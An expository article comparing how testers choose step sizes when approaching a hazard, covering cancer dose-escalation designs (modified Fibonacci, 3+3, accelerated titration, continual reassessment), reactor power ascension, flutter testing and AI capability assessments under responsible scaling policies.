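# Choosing step sizes in drug dose escalation, reactor start-up, flight testing and AI capability assessments

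## What has to be decided when a hazard is approached in steps

People who test new drugs, reactors and aircraft often have to raise a quantity towards a level that may do harm, without knowing exactly where that level is. Calculations, animal studies and scale models narrow the range but leave some uncertainty, so testers raise the quantity in steps and stop after each one to see what has changed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar approach to the computing power used in training, testing their models each time it grows by a factor of two, four or six.

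In all of these fields, the step variable is the quantity that testers raise, such as dose, reactor power, airspeed or computing power. A step, or increment, is the change in that quantity from one round of tests to the next. A hold is the pause after a step, when testers take measurements and someone decides whether to continue. Overshoot means passing the dangerous level before a test has shown that it was near.

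### Four cases

A first-in-human trial gives a new drug to people for the first time, after laboratory and animal studies. A small group, called a cohort, takes a low dose, and if the results are acceptable, another cohort takes a higher one. The subjects may be healthy volunteers or patients. In cancer research they are usually patients whose disease has advanced despite standard treatment. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the main aim of these cancer trials as finding a dose for later trials that test whether the drug works. Researchers count dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects that meet the trial's definition of severe enough to weigh against raising the dose. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the rate of these side effects is acceptable under the trial's rules. The accepted rate is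 typically between a fifth and a third of patients.

A new nuclear reactor takes months to reach full output. After loading the fuel, the operators bring the reactor to criticality, the state in which the chain reaction sustains itself. They first test it at low power, normally below 5 percent of rated power, which is the full thermal power its licence allows. Then they raise the power in steps, holding at several plateaus. At Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, the operator ran more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent, as Power Magazine reported in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. Unlike the doctors, reactor operators know their target level in advance, because engineers have already calculated that the plant can run safely at rated power. The tests check whether the finished plant behaves as calculated.

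An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and heights at which it may fly, and test pilots expand it a little at a time. NASA and Lockheed Martin have been doing this with the X-59, an experimental aircraft they plan to fly at 1.4 times the speed of sound at 55,000 feet, according to the magazine Flying. One danger is flutter, a vibration of the structure that draws energy from the airflow and can grow until parts break. Designers look for it with calculations, wind-tunnel models and vibration tests on the ground. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes flight as the final check.

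The fourth case is the training of an AI model larger than any before it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use more chips, train for longer and buy better processors. It put the largest training run known in mid-2026, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods also make models more capable, so developers use the term effective compute for the training compute that a baseline method without those improvements would need to match a model's measured performance. Developers worry that a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A capability assessment is a round of tests of whether a model is near or past such a threshold.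 *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives as examples the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack.

### The common decisions

The first decision is which quantity to raise. The one people can control is often not the one that does the harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) treats the body's exposure to a drug as more relevant than the dose when comparing people with animals, and exposure can rise faster than the dose. Air loads on an aircraft scale with dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed, so at a given height 10 percent more speed means 21 percent more pressure. The gap is wider with AI. The first version of the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) tracked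 effective compute through general measures such as how well a model predicts text, which is not the ability that people fear.

Another decision is the size of the first step. For healthy volunteers, drug developers commonly take the highest exposure that caused no observed harm in suitable animals, convert it to a human equivalent and reduce it by a safety factor. The European Medicines Agency wants the result to stay below the dose at which the drug is expected to act, unless the developer has a strong reason to go higher. Such a low starting dose may be wrong for patients with a severe disease, because it gives them no chance of benefit. An AI developer starts from the last model it tested and judged acceptable. In 2023, Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model below the threshold of concern, but said it did not know how much further scaling would bring a significant risk of catastrophe.

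Later steps can keep the same difference, keep the same ratio, or shrink in proportion as the level rises.

| Shape | Levels | Each level divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Same difference | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 |
| Same ratio | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Shrinking ratio | 1, 2, 3.3, 5.1 | 2, 1.65, 1.55 |

The series with equal differences uses the percentages of rated power at which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants many American reactors to hold (*Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*, 2013), plus full power at the end. Anthropic chose the fourfold series for effective compute in 2023. The shrinking series comes from *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, a survey of cancer trials, and gives the doses of a "modified Fibonacci" scheme as multiples of the starting dose.

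The names of the shapes can mislead, because equal steps also shrink in proportion. Going from 75 to 100 percent of power is a smaller relative change than going from 25 to 50. The shrinking dose steps still grow in milligrams, from 1 to 1.3 to 1.8 times the starting dose. Only steps with a constant ratio stay the same size in proportion as the danger gets closer. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by suggesting that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling.

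The checks at each hold depend on how the harm would appear. Doctors monitor heart traces, blood samples and drug concentration. Reactor staff measure the power distribution in the core, check the coolant system for leaks, and compare the results with predictions. Flight-test engineers shake the structure and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. AI developers set the model tasks, but the tests may not reveal everything the model can do. Developers therefore also need elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning, prompting or giving it tools. Without elicitation, as Anthropic pointed out, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of a skill that it has.

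The testers must also decide how large to make the safety buffer, which is the gap between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level at which they expect harm. Suppose that a test raises an alarm at level 100 and harm begins at 300, a threefold buffer. If each step doubles the level, the worst case is a test just below 100 that raises no alarm, followed by one just below 200 that does, which leaves room to stop. If each step quadruples the level, the second test is at almost 400, where harm has already begun. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the step, as it was in the figures Anthropic set for itself in 2023. This arithmetic assumes that the test responds at the right level and that the testers know roughly where harm begins. In a drug trial the alarm is usually itself a harm, though a lesser one. The European Medicines Agency wants dosing of healthy volunteers to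 stop after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, so the buffer there is the gap between that reaction and more severe or widespread harm.

Finally, someone must have the authority to approve the next step. European drug trials cannot continue past a planned decision point until the review group has recorded its conclusions in writing, and the European Medicines Agency suggests including experts from outside the study. At a reactor, the licensee names the people who approve the test results at each hold. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors then confirm that the licensee has extrapolated from the tests so far and judged it prudent to go on to the next plateau. In flutter testing, the decision is made by a test director on the ground, who watches the data live and is in contact with the aircraft.

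AI developers have mostly kept the decision in-house. Anthropic's 2023 policy made one staff member responsible for ensuring that the company kept its commitments, with quarterly reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around published risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, the board and the trust must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on the model adding little to existing risk.

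### When a doubling is a small step

None of these series shows by itself whether its steps are cautious. That depends on how steeply harm rises over the step. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that cancer researchers commonly assume an S-shaped logistic curve for the probability of toxicity, with a parameter θ for its slope. In one usual form of that curve, if *p* is the probability of a severe side effect at dose *x*, and *x*₅₀ is the dose at which half the patients suffer one, then

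*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*x* / *x*₅₀)^θ

Doubling the dose multiplies the odds on the left by 2^θ. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a severe side effect at the current dose. If θ is 1, doubling the dose raises the proportion to a little under 10 percent, which most cancer trials would accept. If θ is 4, it raises the proportion to about 46 percent, well beyond what they would accept. To keep the proportion below one in three, a trial could multiply the current dose by about 9.5 on the flat curve (θ = 1), but by only about 1.75 on the steep one (θ = 4).

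The European Medicines Agency therefore asks that dose increments reflect how steeply risk rises with dose and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is harder to handle, because the early steps reveal so little about the slope. At a dose with a 5 percent risk of a severe reaction, a cohort of three patients has roughly a one in seven chance of including a severe case. At lower doses, all three patients would probably look healthy whether risk rises gradually or steeply. Clean results at low doses are reassuring about the doses already tested, but much less so about the next one. Knowledge of the slope has to come largely from animals or related drugs, or, for an AI model, from smaller or earlier models.

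### The price of small steps

Uncertainty about steepness is a reason to take small steps, but smaller steps mean more holds, because each step needs its own. Covering a hundredfold range takes 4 steps if each multiplies the level by four, 7 if each doubles it, and 14 if each adds 40 percent.

Small dose steps in a drug trial can mean that more patients receive doses too low to work. Someone with advanced cancer who receives such a dose has taken on the burdens of a trial for very little. Le Tourneau and colleagues' guiding principle is to expose as few patients as possible to useless doses while preserving safety and keeping recruitment quick. They also tabulated the first human trials of cancer drugs that American regulators later approved. The trastuzumab trial tested 4 dose levels in 18 patients, and the imatinib trial tested 14 levels in 83 patients. More than half of the 21 trials that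 used the traditional design tested 6 or more levels.

Elsewhere, proceeding in steps mainly takes time and money. Reactor owners have typically allowed at least three months for start-up testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards undue delay as a possible sign of poor operation or a faulty design. The Commission also notes that problems found at low power are easier to repair, because a reactor that has produced little energy has accumulated little radioactive material. For AI developers, a serious assessment is slow because it will probably involve training the model further, and a large training run may have to wait or continue in the meantime.

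Large steps require fewer tests but risk overshooting a safe limit. How much harm that does depends on whether the testers can reverse the step. A doctor can stop giving a drug but cannot undo an injury it has already caused. A developer that finds its model has passed a capability threshold can restrict access to the model or even delete it, as Anthropic's 2023 policy provided, but someone may already have stolen a copy.

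### Gradual and abrupt onset

Approaching a hazard in steps protects people best when harm builds gradually, because mild harm then gives warning of severe harm. Many drug reactions develop this way, and the European Medicines Agency suggests that reviewers watch how many subjects have moderate reactions instead of waiting for severe ones. One factor it lists for choosing the dose increment is how reliably doctors can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible.

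Even a gradual harm can appear too late to inform the next step. The agency gives the example of a trial that decides on the next dose from 48 hours of safety data, when a significant event occurs seven days after dosing. Smaller steps would do little to solve this problem. The remedy is to wait longer before the next dose, or at least to review all the earlier cohorts at each decision.

Flutter is a hazard that begins abruptly. An aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, Kehoe writes, and engineers cannot accurately extrapolate the trend in damping (how fast vibrations die away) from lower speeds. They have to fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect the danger. A small step still limits how far past that speed the aircraft can go, but this helps little if the tail comes off as soon as the aircraft reaches it. When harm begins this abruptly, testers need either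 a measurement that changes beforehand or a margin worked out by other means.

Whether AI skills will appear gradually or abruptly is much less settled. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, said that the general trend of improvement was predictable but that it was very difficult to predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a new model of car that might spontaneously become able to reach supersonic speed. The comparison suggests an abrupt change, but his claim was about the difficulty of predicting timing. A skill could emerge unexpectedly and still improve slowly enough for repeated tests to catch it. If it appears more or less complete between two assessments, the developer has to rely on warning signs from easier tasks. Anthropic planned its 2023 autonomy tests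 this way, with tasks simpler than the behaviour it feared. Such tests work only if models master the easier tasks well before the dangerous ones.

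## Fixing dose steps before a trial begins

Cancer researchers have traditionally planned a series of doses before treating the first patient. They base the starting dose on animal studies and work out the later doses from a standard list of percentage increases. During the trial, they use a counting rule to decide whether to move up to the next dose, treat more patients at the same one, or stop.

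### The starting dose

Rubinstein and Simon's *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* describes how American cancer researchers have chosen the starting dose. Toxicologists first find the dose that kills 10 percent of mice, which is roughly the human maximum tolerated dose when both are measured in milligrams per square metre of body surface. The trial starts at a tenth of the mouse dose or a third of the dose that kills 10 percent of beagles, whichever is smaller. The second species matters because mouse data alone did not safely predict the human limit for about a fifth of the roughly 90 drugs in one review. European researchers generally use rats instead of dogs, and their trials have been just as safe.

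Scaling by surface area replaced an older habit of scaling by weight. In *Mouse to Man* (1967), Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute in the United States, recalled that researchers had given an elephant LSD at a dose scaled up by weight from the human one. He called the result a disaster. He also asked why anyone should start at a tenth or a third of an animal dose, and concluded that these fractions came from the personal experience of people who worked with these drugs and had found that doses this low usually caused no trouble. He thought the right fraction depended on the slope of the dose–response curve, and that researchers should state the slope they assumed.

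Suppose a third of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity at the maximum tolerated dose. Under the logistic curve from the previous section, about 5 percent of patients would have one at a tenth of that dose if the slope θ is 1, but only about 1 in 20,000 would if θ is 4. The same fraction of the maximum tolerated dose is therefore much more cautious for some drugs than for others.

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have since agreed on common guidance for drugs against advanced cancer, which the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010). It describes a common approach, which is to start the trial at a tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10 percent of rodents. If a non-rodent species is the better model for people, the trial can start at a sixth of the highest dose that causes no deaths,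 life-threatening effects or irreversible damage in that species. For biological drugs that stimulate the immune system, developers should consider starting at the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect.

### From 1 mg to 12.4 mg

The traditional plan, which researchers call a modified Fibonacci sequence, raises the starting dose by 100 percent, then by 67, 50, 40 and 33 percent, and by 33 percent at every later step. A trial that starts at 1 mg would then give about 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3 and 12.4 mg. In the true Fibonacci series, each number is the sum of the two before it, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. Each number is soon about 1.62 times the one before, so a trial that followed the true series would keep raising the dose by about 62 percent and would reach 21 mg at the seventh dose instead of 12.4 mg.

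The resemblance to the Fibonacci series is slight. The ratios 2, 1.67 and 1.5 all occur early on as ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers, but in a different order. All five percentages fit a simpler pattern, since they are 2/2, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 2/6, rounded, but it is unclear whether anyone chose them for that reason. Published versions differ slightly. Le Tourneau and colleagues give the final increase as 30 to 35 percent, while *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* leaves out the 40 percent step.

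According to Rubinstein and Simon, the steps can safely start large because the first doses should be far below the maximum tolerated dose, and the steps then shrink as the dose approaches it. This fits the usual starting dose well. If the mouse data are right, the maximum tolerated dose is ten times the starting dose, and the trial reaches it after five or six increases, when the steps have shrunk to 33 percent.

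The planned steps get smaller according to how many increases the trial has already made, regardless of how far the dose is from the limit. If the limit is 100 times the starting dose, the trial needs 14 increases to reach it, most of them small steps through harmless and probably useless doses. At three patients per dose, at least 42 people would receive doses below the limit. If the limit is only 1.5 times the starting dose, the trial passes it on the first and largest step.

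### Where the percentages came from

Rubinstein and Simon credit Schneiderman with proposing the decreasing "Fibonacci" increments, but the scheme he described in 1967 was rather different and contained no percentages.

He began with an earlier proposal to add a small fixed amount Δ to the starting dose, then 2Δ, 4Δ, 8Δ and so on. Many physicians thought this too risky, because the steps grew as the dose rose. He suggested instead a search method taken from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Researchers choose a starting dose, a highest possible dose and the number of steps between them. They then take the gaps between successive Fibonacci numbers, reverse their order, and space the doses in proportion to them.

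With five steps between 1 mg and 13 mg, for example, the gaps are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 mg, so the doses are 1, 6, 9, 11, 12 and 13 mg. Unlike the steps of the modified sequence, these shrink even in milligrams. The first step is a sixfold increase, which would alarm most doctors today. The method also needs a ceiling, which a first trial lacks. Schneiderman recognized that if patients reached the ceiling without toxicity, a new search above it would begin with a larger jump than the last one. He had not seen the method in any published account of early dose finding.

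The familiar percentages must therefore have come from somewhere else, and by the 1980s they were routine. *Potential roles for preclinical pharmacology in phase I clinical trials* (1986) describes a modified Fibonacci series that researchers had "empirically defined" and applied to every drug, whatever its pharmacology. It also estimates, from past trials, that comparing drug concentrations in mice and people could avoid 20 to 50 percent of the dose increases.

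There is little evidence for these numbers. When Simon and colleagues later designed alternatives, they used fixed 40 percent steps in their conventional comparison design because they saw no real justification for the Fibonacci steps. The best argument for the traditional series is its safety record, and Le Tourneau and colleagues count safety among the main advantages of the traditional design. But that record does not show that a 67 percent step is better than one of 60 or 80 percent. Many other series of modest steps, with the same stopping rule, would probably have done as well.

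### The "3+3" rule

The usual stopping rule takes its name from its groups of three patients. At each dose, the researchers treat three people and count those with a dose-limiting toxicity:

- If there are none, the next three patients receive the next dose.
- If there is one, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has a dose-limiting toxicity.
- If there are two or more, among either the first three or all six, the trial stops going up and the researchers return to the dose below.

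Investigators accept the lower dose as the maximum tolerated dose once six patients have taken it and no more than one has had a dose-limiting toxicity. This is the American use of the term. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that in Europe and Japan it means the lowest dose that is too toxic.

If *p* is the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at a dose, the chance of moving up from it is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

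The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is affected and none of the next three is.

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Moves up after three patients | Moves up after six | Total chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 33% (one in three) | 29.6% | 13.2% | 42.8% |
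| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 8.2% |

The rule rarely stops at a dose that harms 10 percent of patients and rarely goes past one that harms 60 percent. But when a dose harms one in three, the most that trials usually accept, the chances of stopping and continuing are close to even. Three unharmed patients are weak evidence of safety. Rubinstein and Simon calculate that such a result gives 90 percent confidence only that the true rate of harm is below 55 percent.

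The rule and the step size together determine how far a trial overshoots, and smaller steps make the overshoot much milder but do not prevent it. Suppose the trial has reached a dose with a 5 percent rate of dose-limiting toxicity and the curve is steep, with θ equal to 4. With steps of 33 percent, the rates at the next three doses are about 14, 34 and 62 percent, and the trial has about a one in three chance of reaching the third. If it doubles the dose at each step instead, the next two rates are about 46 and 93 percent, and it has a 97 percent chance of reaching the first of these doses and a 22 percent chance of reaching the second.

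Changing the rule for moving up can matter as much as changing the steps. The "best of five" variant adds patients one at a time when the first results are unclear, and lets the trial move up if no more than two of five patients are affected. This raises the chance of moving up from 43 to 79 percent when the true rate of affected patients is one in three, and from 17 to 50 percent when it is one in two.

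Rubinstein and Simon estimate that, for a wide range of curves, the rule has about an 85 to 90 percent chance of selecting a dose with a toxicity rate of roughly 10 to 45 percent. That band is wide, and the rule does not target any particular rate. It counts only side effects in the first course of treatment, so it can miss harm that builds up later. It also does not use results from earlier doses to decide on the next one.

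Even so, the 3+3 rule has remained popular. Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, already referred to a more or less standard design. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* cites a count that 96.7 percent of the early cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3+3. Researchers can apply the rule without a statistical model or a computer.

### What "modified Fibonacci" meant in practice

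The 3+3 rule does not require any particular set of doses, so its popularity does not show how many trials used the traditional percentages. Penel and Kramar (2012) examined this in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* They collected 327 early cancer trials published in five oncology journals between 1997 and 2008, and classified the 198 single-drug trials by their method of setting doses.

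Penel and Kramar count 81 of 198 trials (41 percent) as modified Fibonacci in their abstract, but 92 of 197 (46 percent) in their main results. The higher figure is the better count of trials that used the label, because it and the other categories add up to 198. The lower figure is the number of these trials whose doses they analysed. The other 11 reports may not have listed every dose, but the paper does not explain the difference. Among the trials that did not use the label, 63 used fixed increases of more than 100 percent, and 28 used fixed increases of less than 33 percent.

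For the 81 trials, Penel and Kramar expressed each dose as a multiple of the starting dose and took the median at each level.

| Dose level | Traditional percentages | True Fibonacci | Median in the trials | Trials reaching this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 77 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 67 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 58 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 13 | 7.8 | 43 |
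| 7 | 12.4 | 21 | 11.9 | 32 |
| 8 | 16.5 | 34 | 15.8 | 19 |
| 12 | 52 | 233 | 38.4 | 3 |

The median ratio of each dose to the previous one was 2.00 for the first step, 1.50 for the second and 1.33 for each of the next four, and then stayed between 1.24 and 1.35. The typical trial therefore raised the dose by less than the traditional percentages at the third and fourth doses. Penel and Kramar also conclude that the ratio never settles at a constant value, but this is less well supported because only five trials reached the eleventh dose and only three reached the twelfth.

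Individual trials varied far more than the medians suggest. The abstract gives a range of 0.80 to 2.08 for the actual ratios, where 0.80 means that the second dose was lower than the first. The upper figure cannot be right, because the results include a ratio of 6 at the fifth dose, and one second dose appears as ten times the first. The discussion gives the same figure as an increase of 208.3 percent, which would be a ratio of 3.08. The table of doses also contains an error, since the average third dose is larger than the largest third dose listed.

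Even so, there is good evidence that researchers used the label loosely. The highest doses at levels eight to twelve are 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 times the starting dose, exactly what doubling at every step would produce. In 13 of the 81 trials, at least one increase was much larger than the modified sequence called for (for example, by more than 50 percent). Penel and Kramar recommend dropping the term and reporting each dose instead. They also warn that journals tend to publish successful trials, so their sample may not represent all trials.

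The survey shows that the modified Fibonacci method remained in use, at least in name and in published trials. *Phase I Clinical Trial Design in Cancer Drug Development* reports, however, that a 1998 workshop of trial investigators, sponsored by the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, concluded that modified Fibonacci steps with three patients per dose were unnecessary and "seldom used". Penel and Kramar suggest that the method survived because it was among the first described, is easy for patients and ethics committees to understand, and needs little statistical or laboratory work.

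### Half-log steps

Some researchers take much larger steps. A half-log step multiplies the dose by the square root of ten, about 3.2, so two steps cover a tenfold range. Toxicologists often use half-log steps in animals when they know little about where a substance becomes toxic. Large steps let them find the toxic range with few animals, and researchers accept the harm from overshooting in animals but not in people. In 1967, Schneiderman called the overshooting that is usual in animal experiments ethically unacceptable in human trials.

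Half-log steps are also common in early human trials of gene and cell therapies, partly because the plausible doses may span several powers of ten, while the disease may be so rare that the trial can recruit only a few patients. Laboratories also can only estimate the number of virus particles or living cells in a dose, so two doses that differ by 33 percent on paper may hardly differ in reality.

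The risk again depends on the slope. If 1 percent of patients have a severe side effect at the current dose, a half-log step raises that share to about 3 percent when θ is 1 and to about 50 percent when θ is 4. Steps of this size therefore make sense when the dose is far below the toxic range, or when investigators have good reason to expect risk to rise slowly.

### What regulators ask for instead

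Under the European Medicines Agency's revised guideline, the company or institution running a trial chooses the dose steps and must justify them. Neither the agency nor the FDA prescribes a fixed series of doses. The agency issued the guideline in 2007, after the drug TGN1412 put six volunteers in intensive care in London, and revised it in 2017, after a volunteer died in a French trial of BIA 10-2474.

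The European Medicines Agency wants the trial protocol to state the largest multiple by which the dose or exposure may rise between cohorts, the maximum number of cohorts, and the highest exposure allowed. For each planned dose, the developer should estimate the exposure and any likely side effects. The developer should initially use animal and laboratory results on how toxicity or drug effects rise with dose to guide the steps, then adjust them using results from earlier cohorts. If a cohort meets a rule for stopping escalation, the researchers may not repeat that dose, and they may test a lower or intermediate dose only if the protocol allows it.

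The agency also asks developers to consider smaller increments, particularly towards the end of escalation, if exposure may rise faster than the dose. For example, if exposure grows as the dose to the power of 1.5, doubling the dose multiplies exposure by about 2.8. Raising the dose by about 59 percent is enough to double exposure.

The FDA guidance for advanced cancer links step size more directly to the slope. Under it, developers should consider "fractional increments rather than dose doubling" when severe toxicity has a steep dose-response curve in animals or appears without earlier warning signs. This makes doubling the ordinary step, which is larger than the traditional percentage increases after the first. Penel and Kramar mention that some authors similarly prefer the Fibonacci series when the curve in animals is steep.

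Neither regulator expresses the slope as a number, but the logistic curve makes this possible. In the earlier example, the rate could rise from 5 percent to no more than one in three, so the odds may grow at most 9.5-fold and the largest acceptable ratio between the doses is 9.5^(1/θ). For each step described so far, the same equation gives the steepest curve on which that step would stay within the limit.

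| Increase in dose | Largest θ at which the rate stays within one in three |
|---|---|
| 216% (half-log) | 2.0 |
| 100% | 3.2 |
| 67% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.6 |
| 40% | 6.7 |
| 33% | 7.9 |

By this calculation, a 33 percent step is safe on all but very steep curves, while doubling the dose is safe only on fairly gentle ones. But the calculation assumes the slope and the current risk are known. A developer has only an estimate of the slope from animals, and cannot tell a 5 percent risk from a 20 percent one after seeing a few unharmed patients. If the current risk is 20 percent, the odds can only double before the risk reaches one in three, so a 33 percent step stays within that limit only if θ is below about 2.4.

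The European Medicines Agency expects developers to adjust the planned doses when results in people differ substantially from the predictions. If the protocol already contains criteria for such a change, the researchers can make it during the trial. Otherwise they may have to submit a substantial amendment, which is a formal change to the approved trial.

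## Changing the dose steps as results arrive

Many trial protocols now include a rule for choosing the next dose from the results so far, so nobody knows the full series of doses until the trial ends.

### Doubling until side effects appear

Simon, Freidlin and colleagues (1997), in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, proposed climbing quickly through doses that are probably harmless and slowing down once patients begin to react. They graded side effects as none or mild (grades 0 and 1), moderate (grade 2), dose-limiting (grade 3) or unacceptable (grade 4), and compared four designs:

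- Design 1 is the conventional one, with three to six patients at each dose and 40 percent steps.
- Design 2 begins with one patient at each dose, still with 40 percent steps.
- Design 3 also begins with one patient at each dose, but takes two 40 percent steps at a time, which roughly doubles the dose.
- Design 4 is like design 3, but counts side effects from every course of treatment when deciding whether to slow down, and not only those from a patient's first course.

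Designs 2, 3 and 4 switch from the fast phase to design 1 when one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or two have moderate side effects. They also allow a patient who has had no more than mild side effects to take a higher dose in the next course (intrapatient escalation).

Past trials could not show how these designs would perform, because each had followed its own plan. Simon and colleagues therefore built a model of how patients react:

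*y* = log(*d* + α*D*) + *b* + *e*

Here *y* is the severity of the reaction, *d* is the current dose, and *D* is the total dose from earlier courses. The parameter α sets how much those earlier doses add to the harm, *b* is the patient's own sensitivity, and *e* is random variation from one course to the next. Three cut-off values of *y* separate the four levels of severity. Fitting this model to 20 real trials of nine drugs gave 20 versions of it, and each design ran 1,000 times on each version. The simulated patients all stayed for three courses.

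| Average per simulated trial | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Worst side effect none or mild | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Worst side effect grade 3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Worst side effect grade 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

Simon and colleagues regard patients with no more than mild side effects as undertreated, because their doses were probably too low to work. Under design 4, about 18 fewer patients are undertreated than under design 1, and about two more have severe side effects. But the share of patients with severe side effects more than doubles, mainly because the trial enrols far fewer people at harmless doses. A person deciding whether to join would care more about this share than about the number of patients with severe side effects.

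All four designs were about equally good at finding the maximum tolerated dose. Design 2 uses fewer patients than design 1 but isn't necessarily faster, because it needs as many rounds of dosing. The doubling in designs 3 and 4 shortens the trial even when there are plenty of patients.

The drugs behind these averages differed widely. In the fitted trials, the dose at which a typical patient would begin to have moderate side effects ranged from about 3 to about 500 times the starting dose. Fast steps help most when the starting dose is far below that level, but they are dangerous when severe side effects begin at doses only slightly above it. In one trial of 9-aminocamptothecin, the fitted model implies that a dose 18 percent above the threshold for moderate side effects would cause dose-limiting ones in a typical patient, and a dose 34 percent above it would cause unacceptable ones. Doubling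 the dose could pass all three thresholds at once, so the moderate side effects that should end the fast phase would never appear. Designs 2 and 4 each added more than three patients with grade 4 side effects in this trial and two others with very steep curves, but one or fewer in 12 of the 20 trials.

*Accelerated Titration Designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) reviews 36 trials that used these designs, with 911 patients in total. Two of the three authors had helped to design the method. During the fast phase, only four trials went past the dose that researchers eventually recommended. Thirteen patients died of side effects, one of them during a fast phase. Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that the fast phase may have contributed to some later overdoses by bringing the trial to the toxic range in larger steps.

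The researchers in these trials mostly chose drugs from familiar classes, or biological drugs with little risk of severe, irreversible harm. Many also made the design more cautious. Some ended the fast phase at the first side effect of any kind, and most of those who changed the later steps cut them from 40 percent to between 15 and 30 percent. Sixteen of the 36 trials did not allow an individual patient's dose to be raised. The good safety record therefore applies to selected drugs under modified rules. Like the FDA, Dancey and colleagues advise smaller steps when toxicity rises steeply with dose, and also for drugs that may cause irreversible organ damage.

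### Steps based on blood levels

Blood tests can show how close a patient is to a toxic exposure before any side effects appear. In pharmacologically guided escalation, researchers set the target at the total drug exposure measured in mice at the dose that kills 10 percent of them. Total exposure is the area under the curve of drug concentration over time. While patients' exposure stays below the target, researchers treat one patient at each dose and usually double the dose for the next. Once a patient reaches the target or has a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial switches to the 3+3 rule with steps of around 40 percent.

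Le Tourneau and colleagues explain why few researchers adopted this method. Laboratories had to analyse each patient's blood before doctors could treat the next, and exposures measured in mice were hard to apply to trials with a different dosing schedule. People also differ in how fast they clear a drug. If the latest patient clears it three times as fast as most people, doubling the dose will give a typical next patient six times the latest patient's exposure. The method worked well for some anthracyclines and platinum compounds, but not for antifolates, whose levels vary widely between patients.

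Few formal rules for setting doses yet use measurements of drug levels in patients' blood. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found 491 papers since 1990 that proposed new dose-finding designs, and only 23 of these designs used such measurements. The results often arrive too late for the next dose decision, and the first few cohorts provide too little data for a reliable model.

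### Re-estimating the whole curve

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley and two colleagues introduced in 1990, uses every result so far to estimate the risk at every dose. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) contrasts such designs with the standard design, which it calls "memoryless".

Lévy and colleagues used the method to test ssHHT, a leukaemia drug, at 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day. As they describe in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)*, they first guessed the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity at each dose from experience and earlier publications. They wanted the dose at which 33 percent of patients would have one. The model for the risk *p* was

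*p* = e^(3 + *ad*) / (1 + e^(3 + *ad*))

The trial team chose a label *d* for each dose so that the formula gave their initial guesses when *a* was 1. For 6 mg, with a guess of 50 percent, *d* is −3. For 0.5 mg, with a guess of 5 percent, *d* is about −5.94. Because all the labels are negative, a larger *a* means a lower risk at every dose. The team gave *a* an exponential probability distribution with a mean of 1 to represent their uncertainty.

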